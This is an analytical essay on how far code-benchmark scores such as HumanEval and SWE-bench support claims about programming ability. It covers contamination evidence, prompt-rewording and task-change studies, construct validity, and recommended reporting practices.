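Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorisation in a model's output. Siddiq and colleagues searched for clones of HumanEval's reference solutions in the programs generated by the five models they studied. The closest type of clone is identical to the original apart from layout and comments. The next type may also differ in names and values, and the loosest may have added or deleted lines as well.

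At its default temperature, GPT-3.5 cloned 4 solutions exactly, 11 when renaming was allowed and 32 under the loosest definition. The figures for CodeGen-2.5 were 1, 5 and 21. The other three models produced no exact clones from the original prompts. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that HumanEval had contaminated the training of GPT-3.5 and CodeGen-2.5.

Contamination is possible, but the evidence is thin. HumanEval functions are short, and two competent programmers may write the same one, so a better model should produce more clones even without contamination. When the prompts were corrected, the number of GPT-3.5's loosest clones rose from 32 to 42, although unfamiliar wording should make recall harder. StarCoder, which the researchers consider uncontaminated, also produced 2 exact clones from the corrected prompts. They based that judgment partly on a search tool that did not find HumanEval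 in the Stack, but Riddell and colleagues found matches there for 31 solutions.

Reciting text that was never in the prompt is much stronger evidence of leakage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one HumanEval problem, then let it continue past its answer. They counted another test problem as leaked only if the model wrote out its complete signature, docstring and reference solution, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

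| Base model | HumanEval problems recited with their solutions |
|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% |

After solving HumanEval/66, ERNIE wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, including the misspelling "for examble". A model can't reproduce someone else's typo through general programming skill. However, this test can't rule out contamination, because a model may know a solution without reciting it in this situation.

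The researchers then marked every leaked problem as wrong, which lowered ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.66%. The 3.66% is a minimum rather than an estimate of ERNIE's ability, because HumanEval problems are easy for current models and ERNIE could probably solve many of them without having seen the answers.

Memorisation can also help without producing a copy. Zhao et al. (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on a quarter of the problems from two benchmarks. In one example, the model failed a problem it had trained on. In another, it wrote a correct program, and no existing detection method flagged the problem as leaked. A search for copied text would miss cases like these.

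### Why rewording alone can't settle the question

It may seem that a model with memorised answers would fail once the wording changed. Yang and colleagues' main experiment is a strong reason to doubt this. They had a language model rephrase HumanEval's problems and solutions, varying the names and coding style, and then trained CodeLlama on the result. The scores below are on the original HumanEval, in percent:

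| Training | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| Rephrased problems in Python | 67.7 | 81.1 |
| Problems translated into C | 45.7 | 48.2 |
| Original test problems | 100 | 100 |

A check for 10-gram overlap detected none of the rephrased problems, although training on them had more than doubled both models' scores. Knowledge of one wording therefore carries over to another. Yang and colleagues trained on new wording and tested on the original, whereas a prompt-sensitivity test uses new wording on a model that may have trained on the original. There is no obvious reason the effect would work in only one direction.

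Rewording a problem is therefore a weak test for memorisation. The score may stay stable because the model can still match the new wording to a problem it memorised, and a drop can occur because the new text is harder or has lost a detail.

New wording may even improve results by keeping a model from recalling a memorised wrong solution. Akli and colleagues attribute 14 of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's gains on LiveCodeBench to new variable names that had this effect. To test this explanation, they could change only the variable names and see whether the old wrong solution disappears.

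### Changing the task itself

A more revealing test changes the task but leaves most of the text alone. If the model still writes a program for the old task, it has ignored the change. Karmakar and D'Ambros (2022), in *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, ran this test on Codex, which had solved 96% of 115 problems from the HackerRank website without any examples. One problem asked for the sum of the elements in a set. When they changed "sum" to "product", Codex still wrote a program that printed the sum.

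Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems*, extending work that they had presented in 2022, measured how often this happens. They reversed three beginners' problems and had Codex write 20 programs for each:

| Original task | Reversed task | Solved before | Solved after | Programs for the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
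| Check for ascending order | Check for descending order | 71% | 40% | 3 of 20 |
| Sort in ascending order | Sort in descending order | 54% | 35% | None reported |
| Is the circle inside the rectangle? | Is the rectangle inside the circle? | 22% | 0% | 2 of 20 |

Codex recalled the wrong program in only 5 of its 45 failures. Most of the other failed programs took a suitable approach but got details wrong, such as printing extra output or omitting line breaks. If Shirafuji and colleagues had reported only the scores, recall would have looked like a much more common cause of failure than it was.

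Replacing the variable names in ten problems with neutral letters lowered Codex's average from 54.6% to 42.0%. One possible explanation is memorisation, and another is that the original names carried information, such as `H` for height.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports a different result for a model of the same period. AlphaCode's solve rate fell sharply when the researchers gave it a related but different problem, and hardly changed when they described the same problem differently. Its developers take this as evidence that it used the description instead of trying every solution that suits the general topic.

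#### EvoEval

EvoEval, which Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, introduced, contains both kinds of change, reworded problems and new tasks. GPT-4 rewrote HumanEval problems and supplied solutions and tests for the new tasks, which the researchers checked by hand. They ran 51 models, with these average changes relative to the original scores:

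| Version | Change to the problem | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose | Same task in more words | −3.4% for instruction-tuned models, +0.5% for base models |
| Concise | Same task in fewer words | −4.0% for instruction-tuned models, +2.1% for base models |
| Subtle | One small change to the requirements | −24.0% |
| Creative | A new task with an unusual story | −50.2% |
| Difficult | Extra requirements | −58.7% |
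| Combine | Two problems merged into one | −78.1% |

The drop for Subtle compares the same 100 problems before and after the change. Against a baseline of all 164 problems, the drop is only 5.0%, because the 100 that Xia and colleagues altered were easier than average. The last three rows use all 164 problems as the baseline, so they probably understate the drops.

Changing the task slightly thus lowered scores about six times as much as rewording it. The models may have reproduced memorized solutions to the old problems, but the new requirements may also have made some tasks harder. In one Subtle problem, for instance, the program must count only lowercase vowels instead of all vowels. Running the failed programs on the old tests would show how many of them counted all the vowels.

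Xia and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models lost more from rewording because they had overfitted to HumanEval's exact descriptions. But these models also tended to have higher scores, so they had more solved problems that rewording could turn into failures and fewer failed ones that it could fix. The rewordings also changed more than style, since the verbose versions could contain extra hints and the concise ones could omit examples.

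The larger drops on new tasks are even harder to interpret. Xia and colleagues built 1,074 further problems from a template that joins two HumanEval descriptions with "First" and "Next", so that one function's output becomes the other's input. GPT-4 had solved both parts of 1,018 of these problems, but it solved only 75% of the combinations. A model that had only memorised the two solutions could have written both and called one after the other, so difficulty in combining steps explains the drop at least as well as memorisation does.

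#### Dynamic benchmarks

A dynamic benchmark generates new versions of its problems for each evaluation, so developers can't train on the exact test. Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) tried to do this in *DyCodeEval* without making the problems harder. Their system keeps the algorithm of a HumanEval or MBPP problem and changes the story around it. In one example, a request to split a string into words became a task about finding keywords in social media posts for a recommendation system.

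Claude 3.5 Sonnet first proposes a setting, such as banking or healthcare. It then gives each input a meaning in that setting, rewrites the description, and checks whether the new text keeps the original idea and whether the old reference solution still solves the problem. If either check fails, the process starts again. Using 50 settings with 50 contexts each gives 2,500 combinations per problem.

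Some of the 18 models in the study did much worse on the new versions, which Chen, Pusarla and Ray take as a possible sign of contamination. But a longer story is also harder to read, even if the algorithm is the same. Because the old solution still passes, a model that recognises the problem behind the story can also recall the answer. The method prevents training on the exact text, but it doesn't fully separate memory from ability.

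In 2026, researchers applied the idea of changed tasks to coding agents with MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of larger programming jobs. In a replication for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% on the altered tasks, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be somewhat harder, so familiarity with the originals may not explain the whole drop of 13 to 16 points.

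The agents' own statements are more specific evidence. On 9 of 63 tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests. The older Kimi-K3 did so on 1 of 63. The paper also cites an earlier audit in which Kimi K3.1 kept following such a rule after the researchers had edited the task to contradict it. Codex did much the same when it printed the sum although the problem asked for the product.

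### Causes that fit current models

Lost information is the best-supported explanation for a fall in score. Models from 2025 lost points on HumanEval when Akli and colleagues removed a requirement, and GPT-4.1-mini recovered most of its loss when Richter and Papadakis let it ask about the missing details. There is also direct evidence for software faults, from the damaged JSON replies, and for noise, from GPT-5.4's changing results on identical prompts.

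There is less evidence that current models find reworded programming problems harder to understand. Romanou and colleagues found little effect from paraphrases on most models, and they tested only multiple-choice questions.

At least ERNIE and MiMo have certainly memorised HumanEval, but that doesn't show that memorisation explains prompt sensitivity. The closest test so far suggests that it plays a small part. When Richter and Papadakis removed requirements, their three models lost similar shares of their scores on HumanEval+ and on LiveCodeBench problems too new to be in the training data. Models that depended mainly on remembered HumanEval prompts should have lost much more on HumanEval+. However, this experiment removed information, and rewording a prompt without changing the task could give a different result.

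A more direct test would give the same paraphrases and the same small task changes to the four base models, which vary widely in how much of HumanEval they recite. If memorisation causes the drops, ERNIE and MiMo should lose far more than DeepSeek and Hy3 when the task changes, and many of their programs that fail the changed task should pass the original tests. If all four lose similar amounts on the paraphrases, the new wording is the more likely cause.

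## What a HumanEval-style score supports

A model that passes 95% of HumanEval has solved about 156 of 164 short problems, and readers of such a score often conclude that the model can program. Whether they are right is a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the ability people use the benchmark to measure. The same 95% can be good evidence for a modest claim but not for an ambitious one.

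### From "passes 95%" to "can program"

The conclusion that the model can program needs at least five premises besides the score:

1. The score would be about the same with other prompts for the same tasks.
2. The prompts resemble what people ask for.
3. The tasks resemble programming work.
4. The problems are new to the model.
5. The tests catch wrong code.

#### Equivalent prompts

There is better evidence that average scores are stable than that results on single problems are. Paraphrasing multiple-choice questions barely changed most newer models' scores, but individual results can flip in both directions. Akli and colleagues found that vaguer wording clearly lowered HumanEval scores. The drop didn't grow with the amount of text changed, which they take as a sign that models depend on memorised text. Another possible explanation is that losing even one word can remove a detail the model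 needs.

The best defence of this premise is that many published prompt variants lost information or contained errors, so they exaggerate the effect of switching to a truly equivalent prompt. I would accept the premise as roughly true of benchmark averages for most current models, though each new model needs its own check.

#### Realistic prompts and tasks

HumanEval's prompts are unlike most of what developers now type. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, programs in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands. Developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns. A HumanEval prompt gives the whole task at once and doesn't let the developer follow up. But the format does match one real use, in which a code editor completes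 a function after the programmer has typed the signature and docstring.

The tasks are also a narrow sample of programming work. Only 12.1% of the prompts in SWE-chat asked for new code, while 18.2% asked the agent to explain existing code or behaviour, 12.6% concerned the version-control system Git, and 12.1% concerned debugging. These developers had all agreed to public logging, so they may not be typical, but writing standalone functions is very unlikely to be the main part of most developers' work.

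However, a test can predict performance in a job without resembling it. If models that write better short functions also tend to do better at other coding tasks, HumanEval could be a useful proxy. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, accept this for models that are far apart in ability, since stronger models tend to do better on most coding tasks.

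Shibaev and colleagues also show that training for a benchmark can raise scores on it without consistently improving performance on related tasks. They tested seven models that other teams had trained to resolve software issues, the task in SWE-bench. This training had raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by 13 to 33 points; Skywork-SWE, for example, scored 38%, up from its base model's 7%. They gave all seven models three other tasks from Django, the project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified, as well as problems from LiveCodeBench. The trained models did worse than their base models in 18 of the 28 comparisons and better in 10. The models were tested without the tools they had learned to use, so the results may understate how much the training carried over. Developers have had five years to optimise for HumanEval, which makes it a less trustworthy proxy than it was in 2021.

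#### New problems and strong tests

At least two recent base models can recite most of HumanEval, so the problems are not new to them. These models might be able to solve most of the problems without having seen them, but the evidence would have to come from other tests, because their HumanEval scores add little.

The premise about tests is the easiest to fix, because HumanEval+ catches many incorrect programs that pass the original tests. But both versions check only what a function returns. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) proposes a standard form for documenting evaluations, and its completed form for HumanEval lists production code quality and complex system design among the things the benchmark is not suitable for assessing.

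### A format-specific skill or a lower bound

If a model solves a problem in its original wording but fails it after a careful paraphrase, one view is that the failure shows the original pass reflected skill with a particular kind of prompt, because understanding a task includes recognising it in other words. Nobody would say that a programmer knows how to write `intersperse` if they can do it only when the function has that name.

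Shibaev and colleagues report an example of such a skill. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to finish Django methods when given the first half, and its score on that task rose from 51.0% to 64.1%. But its score for writing the whole body from a signature and docstring, which is much closer to HumanEval, fell from 52.9% to 19.8%. The first result alone would therefore give a misleading picture of the model's programming ability.

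On the other view, a score is a lower bound on what the model can do, because a failure under one prompt doesn't show that the ability is missing. The same experiment also supports this view. The model's LiveCodeBench score barely changed, from 15.2% to 15.0%, and Shibaev and colleagues attribute the low scores to overfitting to the output format. The model could apparently still program about as well as before, but on some tasks it no longer gave its answer in a usable form.

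#### Rules that turn failures into passes

The most direct evidence for the lower-bound view comes from *From Failing to Passing*, which tests whether better wording can get a model to solve problems it had failed. Its method searches for rules of the form "if this pattern appears, make this edit, except in these cases". One rule replaces mathematical symbols in the constraints with plain English. The rules may restate or reorder information but not add any.

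The search starts with six handwritten rules. GPT-5-mini proposes changes based on which problems the current rules fixed or broke, and a new set is kept only if it leads to more solved problems than the set it came from. Sets that help with different problems all stay in the pool, and some new sets combine two of them. GPT-4o-mini then applies the finished rules to each problem description, and the model under test writes the code.

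In one LiveCodeBench problem, the task is to add up all the numbers that appear as substrings of a string of digits. Codestral-22B failed with the original description, which states the task in mathematical notation with raw formatting code. It passed with a rewritten description that put the sum into words and gave the constraints in plain English.

The method has a second part, in which GPT-4o-mini rewrites the description after seeing an error message. The full system, DualFix, tries this first and then the rules. In the comparison condition, self-fix, the model sees its own failed program and the error message and tries again. These are the results on 300 LiveCodeBench problems:

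| Model | Solved at first | Fixed by self-fix | Fixed by rules alone | Fixed by DualFix, up to three error rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 106 | 9 of 194 (4.6%) | 23 (11.9%) | 40 (20.6%) |
| Codestral-22B | 110 | 15 of 190 (7.9%) | 41 (21.6%) | 57 (30.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 228 | 20 of 72 (27.8%) | 26 (36.1%) | 33 (45.8%) |

The rules used for Claude Haiku 4.5 came from the search on Codestral, so they are not specific to one model. If the rewritten descriptions add no information, Haiku was capable of solving at least 26 of the 72 problems it failed.

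But Haiku might not score 254 out of 300 with the new prompts. That figure counts problems solved with either prompt, and the researchers rewrote only the problems that a model had failed, so they didn't test whether the rules would break problems it had solved. Other rewordings would also look helpful by this method. Akli and colleagues found that vaguer wording fixed 52 LiveCodeBench problems for Claude Sonnet 4 and broke 64, but counting only the fixes would have shown a gain of 5 points. For Haiku, the rules fixed only six more problems than self-fix did. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the descriptions, so some of the gain may have come from its understanding of the problems rather than Haiku's.

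#### Which view is right

The two views suit different purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a model could ever solve a kind of problem should look for the best prompt. But people about to use the model need to know how often their own prompts will work, and a better prompt doesn't help them if they can't identify it in advance.

The lower-bound view also accounts only for failures that may understate a model's ability. A pass may overstate it if the model has memorised the solution or the tests are weak. HumanEval has both problems, so its score is a lower bound only after evaluators have addressed them.

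I think the first view is stronger for ordinary claims about usefulness, because when people say a model "can program", they partly mean that it works reliably under reasonable wordings. But a failure under one wording doesn't show that a model merely imitates. The evidence fits better with models that have a general skill and use it unreliably.

### When tuning the prompt becomes tuning to the test

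Choosing a good prompt is legitimate if the evaluator chooses it using separate problems, applies it to every test problem and adds no information about the answers. The evolved rules meet the first condition, because the search used 755 LiveCodeBench problems and the final test used the other 300.

Rules in plain English can still overfit. When the researchers started the search without the handwritten rules, the search produced rules that raised accuracy on the training problems but not on the test problems. A developer who had reported the training result would have mistaken overfitting for a better way of writing prompts.

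The error-based part of DualFix goes further by showing GPT-4o-mini how many tests the program passed, along with the input and expected output of the first one it failed. The new program is then scored on the same tests. This is a reasonable way to repair code when a developer has a failing test, but the result is not comparable with an ordinary pass@1 score. Even when applying the rules, the researchers used the tests to identify which problems got a second prompt.

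The same concern applies to coding agents. *SWE-rebench* (2025) warns that teams often develop their prompts and tools on parts of SWE-bench and then report results on it, which may fit the whole system to the benchmark's peculiarities. A simple test is to freeze the prompt and run it on problems that appeared afterwards. If the gain disappears, it came from tuning the prompt to the benchmark.

### Do benchmarks set in real repositories escape the problem?

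SWE-bench has more realistic tasks than HumanEval. As *UTBoost* (2025) describes it, the agent receives an issue from one of 12 Python projects, along with the project's code, and writes a patch. Some tests check that the patch fixes the issue, and others check that it hasn't broken anything that worked before. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks that professional developers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests.

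But each task still has one description, usually much fuller than what a developer would type. *Saving SWE-Bench*, by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, was an early attempt to correct this by rewriting existing tasks in the style of real requests. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) write that these rewrites changed several properties at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a change in performance. They set out to separate their effects.

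One study compared 718 opening requests from SWE-chat with the descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated only the problem or added minor context such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. The tone was casual in 87% of the real requests and formal in 94% of the benchmark descriptions.

They then built 381 tasks in several versions with the same code and tests. All seven models scored lower on the versions that matched real requests, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The score of the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. None of the seven was among the strongest models of the time.

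#### Missing information again

In the controlled versions, information mattered much more than style. When GPT-5.4 rewrote the full descriptions in a casual style but kept every detail, the results of the four models tested did not change significantly. Removing the reproduction steps, the details of the software environment and other context from bug reports lowered the success rate by only 1.8 points on average. Removing the desired behaviour lowered it by another 8.0 points.

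*Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In 441 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, reproduction steps helped agents less than sentences that suggested a fix.

As on HumanEval, missing information lowered scores more than a change of style did. Part of the 6.4-point drop may come from tests that rejected reasonable patches. For example, if a user writes only that a server crashes on empty input, the agent could make it return an empty result or a clear error message, but the tests may accept only one.

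Kim and colleagues also report that realistic requests can change rankings, citing MiMo V2.5 Pro's rise from fourth place to second. This is weaker evidence than the change in rank suggests, because MiMo gained only 1.5 points on Qwen3.7 Plus, going from 1.0 point behind on the original descriptions to 0.5 ahead on the realistic ones. The paper's text gives this shift as 3.7 points. The other six models kept their order relative to one another.

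#### Requirements that arrive in pieces

Real users can add details they left out of their first request. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) converts 75 repository tasks into conversations with a simulated user. The user begins with a vague request, inspects the agent's files and reveals further requirements one at a time. The original tasks' checks then score the final code.

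With full instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks and GPT 5.5 solved 48.0%. In conversation, they solved 26.7% and 24.7%. Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 21.3% to 18.8%, so it trailed the other two models by much less in conversation.

An audit of the failures shows that more than wording caused this drop. About a third of the recorded causes were coding mistakes, and another third were requirements that the agent had heard and forgotten. Real programming work includes keeping track of requirements, which a single HumanEval prompt can't test. About 12% of the causes were requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, which are faults in the test.

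Stronger models generally still perform better in conversation. *SWE-Together* (2026), which rebuilt 109 tasks from recorded user sessions, found that stronger agents usually succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections.

#### Sensitivity to the agent's instructions

Repository benchmarks add a new kind of prompt sensitivity because the model works inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and working procedure. In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) turned SWE-bench Verified into conversations and gave three versions of an agent the same tools. One was the standard OpenHands agent. Another was told to list the details it needed, mark the unknown ones and ask the user about them.

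With the standard agent, GPT-5 solved 47.5% of the tasks and GPT-5-mini 34.3%. With the new instructions, GPT-5 solved 58.0% and GPT-5-mini 58.8%. The instructions raised GPT-5-mini's score by more than 24 points and erased GPT-5's lead. A reader who saw only the standard result would have underestimated how well the smaller model can do this work.

*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 79.8% depending on the harness. Gorinova and colleagues work at Tessl, which has built its own harness, but these figures come from a public leaderboard.

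#### Tests and definitions

Realistic tasks don't guarantee strong tests either. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified and rescored the 30 leading agents. The scores it lists fell by about 11 to 17 points, and one agent moved from eighth place to second because its score fell less than those of the agents it passed.

Repository benchmarks usually don't define the ability they test. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines nine benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use for their newest models. Eight had enough documentation to analyze what they measure, and only two of those stated it explicitly. Seven of the eight reported a pass rate as a main result. Berndt and colleagues argue that a pass rate is evidence for the specific work in the tasks, such as writing a patch, and doesn't establish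 that an agent can design a system or review code, though they don't call any of the benchmarks invalid.

Moving to real repositories therefore makes the tasks much more realistic and leaves the other premises in need of support.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks recommends

These weaknesses are also common outside programming. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences, of which 5.7% tested code generation. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were open to dispute. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

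The percentages are approximate, since one expert read most of the papers and agreement on a sample with two readers was moderate. The review also left out benchmarks that companies had released without publishing at these conferences. Its eight recommendations still apply directly to code:

| Recommendation | Application to a HumanEval-style test |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | State that the test covers short functions, and name what it leaves out |
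| Measure only that ability | Check whether the reply format or answer extraction affects scores |
| Choose representative tasks | Sample problems deliberately and include reworded versions |
| Explain any reuse of data | Report how a new version differs from the original |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some problems private and test for leaks |
| Use statistics | Give a margin of error with every main score |
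| Analyse errors | Find out whether failures come from coding or something else |
| Justify the claim | Connect the tasks to the use that readers care about |

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and conclude that it is generally valid for what it contains, but they doubt that the score measures logical reasoning. Similarly, HumanEval is a reasonable test of writing short Python functions, with the reservations above, but problems arise when people treat its score as a measure of programming in general.

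### How much a score of 95% can support

| Claim | Further evidence needed | Support from 95% on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves these prompts in this template | Stronger tests, a check on extraction | Strong |
| It solves the same tasks in other words | Scores on checked variants | Moderate for the average, weak for any one problem |
| It can write short Python functions | New problems of the same kind | Moderate, if the model hasn't memorised the test |
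| It ranks above model B | Paired results on the same problems, more than one template | Depends on the gap, and often none |
| It is better than model B at coding in general | Several kinds of coding task | Weak |
| It can build software | Work in repositories, changing requirements, review by people | Almost none |

HumanEval scores can support a ranking only up to a point, because strong models leave few problems unsolved. Suppose model B solves 156 of the 164 problems, and model A solves all of those and some others. By the paired test for gains and losses, A must solve at least six more problems than B, for a score of 162, before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. If B solves 159 problems (97%), no model can score significantly higher, since even a perfect score would mean only five gains and no losses, which gives a p-value of 0.06.

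Further down the scale, a HumanEval-style score can distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. A model that solves 150 problems is almost certainly better at this kind of task than one that solves 90, whichever prompt template is used, unless contamination or an extraction fault explains the gap.

The claim about building software fails for a different reason. HumanEval doesn't test whether a model can read a codebase, adapt to a requirement that changes halfway or respond to a reviewer who rejects the design. Better statistics or more paraphrases would make the score more reliable, but they wouldn't add these tasks. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study of 456,000 changes that agents proposed to real projects, in which acceptance rates were 35% to 64%, although leading agents score above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Acceptance rates and benchmark scores measure different things, since reviewers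 turn down changes for many reasons besides faulty code, but acceptance is closer to what "can build software" means.

### What to report with a score

Two studies by overlapping teams show why a score alone isn't enough. Akli and colleagues report that Codestral-22B solved 23.0% of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. In *From Failing to Passing*, the same model solved 36.7% of 300 problems from what appears to be the same set. Both studies used greedy decoding, and the gap is far too large to be explained by sampling error. The template, the extraction rule or another part of the set-up must differ, but the papers don't give enough detail to tell which.

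A short report would prevent most such puzzles. The figures in this example are invented:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and decoding | Exact model version, temperature 0, one program per prompt |
| Benchmark and tests | HumanEval+, with version number |
| Template | Full text, including any system message |
| Extraction rule | Last marked code block; no code found in 1 of 984 replies |
| Number of variants | 5 paraphrases per problem, all checked by a person |
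| Original score | 150 of 164 (91.5%) |
| Mean over variants | 148 of 164 (90.2%) |
| Spread over variants | 145 to 151 (88.4% to 92.1%) |
| Worst case, original included | 136 of 164 (82.9%) |
| Flips, lost and gained | 4 and 5; 5 and 4; 6 and 4; 7 and 4; 9 and 4 |
| Repeat of the original prompt | 2 lost, 2 gained |

Without the repeat run, a reader might attribute all nine losses in the last variant to the new wording. Testing a model on the original, five variants and one repeat takes 1,148 short programs, which is little work by current standards.

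The report should also state how the evaluator chose the template and how many they tried. For agents, Gorinova and colleagues would add the harness and environment versions, and at least one run that changes something other than the model.
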